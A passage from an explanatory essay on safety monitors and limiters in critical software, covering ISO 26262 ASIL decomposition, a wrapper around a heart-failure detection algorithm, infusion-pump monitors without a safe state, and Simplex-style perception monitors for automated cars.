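ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, allows ASIL decomposition, in which engineers split a safety requirement between two independent parts. They can divide an ASIL D requirement between parts at C and A or two parts at B, or they can assign all of ASIL D to one part and leave the other with ordinary quality management. Each part must be able to meet the original requirement alone. Engineers must show that neither part can make the other fail, through memory, timing or the data they exchange, and that no single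 cause can disable both.

A carmaker could use the last split for a generated brake program and a small verified limiter. It couldn't fairly claim to have two independent ASIL B parts if the same model had written both from the same misunderstood requirement. None of these rules exempts the larger part from all checking if its failure matters for safety.

### The wrapper around a heart-failure algorithm

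Innolitics would similarly confine the cardiologists' heart-failure algorithm in its hypothetical example. It would treat the algorithm as a "black box" and build a wrapper around it that rejects recordings with the wrong format or poor quality, catches crashes so that the system stays in a safe state, and checks that each result is within expected bounds before a clinician sees it.

Suppose the algorithm returns a probability of heart failure between 0 and 1:

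| Error | Does the wrapper catch it? |
|---|---|
| Half of the recording is missing. | Yes, the input check rejects it. |
| The algorithm crashes. | Yes, the wrapper reports that there is no result. |
| The algorithm returns 1.7. | Yes, the output check rejects it. |
| The algorithm treats 250 measurements a second as 500, so a pulse of 70 looks like 140. | Only if someone thought to compare the two rates. |
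| The algorithm returns 0.03 for a patient with heart failure. | No, because 0.03 is a normal result. |

An algorithm that returned 0.03 for everyone would pass every output check. If 2% of the people wearing the heart monitor had heart failure, the algorithm would be right about the other 98% but miss every patient who needed help.

Besides the wrapper, Innolitics sets requirements for sensitivity (the share of ill patients the algorithm detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears), and testing against those requirements should expose the useless algorithm. The wrapper is still worth having because crashes and corrupted recordings happen, but it doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate.

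A limiter works better on the pump than on diagnostic software because one kind of pump harm comes from a number that is too high for any patient, while a missed diagnosis looks the same as a correct result for a healthy person.

### When there is no safe state

A monitor needs a safe state to switch the system to. Stopping an infusion pump isn't safe for a patient whose blood pressure depends on the drug. Suppose the main program fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, the monitor misses one in 10,000 of those failures and stops the pump for the rest, and one stop in 100 kills the patient. The stops then cause about one death in 100,000 hours, 100 times the rate at which failures get past the monitor. False alarms would cause additional deaths.

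The maker could add a backup that continues at the last safe rate until a nurse arrives. This would help if the patient's needs changed slowly. An airliner in flight needs a backup that can fly and land it, and engineers have to verify that backup as thoroughly as a main controller.

### When the monitor needs the same judgement

A monitor that checks whether an automated car has overlooked a pedestrian must itself detect the pedestrian. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to this kind of perception, and notes that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to faults that learned components share. A simple distance sensor could detect a person standing in front of the car without recognising them as a person, but it couldn't tell that a child on the pavement was about to run out.

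The overdoses in Panama would also have been hard to catch with a fixed limit, because a treatment time twice as long as one patient needed could have been right for another. A monitor would have needed the patient's prescription and the positions of the metal blocks, and would have had to calculate the dose independently.

Even a pump's limiter can grow in this way. A limit of 10 millilitres an hour might be too low for some drugs and too high for others, so the maker adds a list of drugs. The right limit may also depend on the patient's weight and the strength of the solution in the bag, so the limiter needs those too. Each addition lets the limiter catch more wrong doses, but also adds code to verify and data that it shares with the program it checks.
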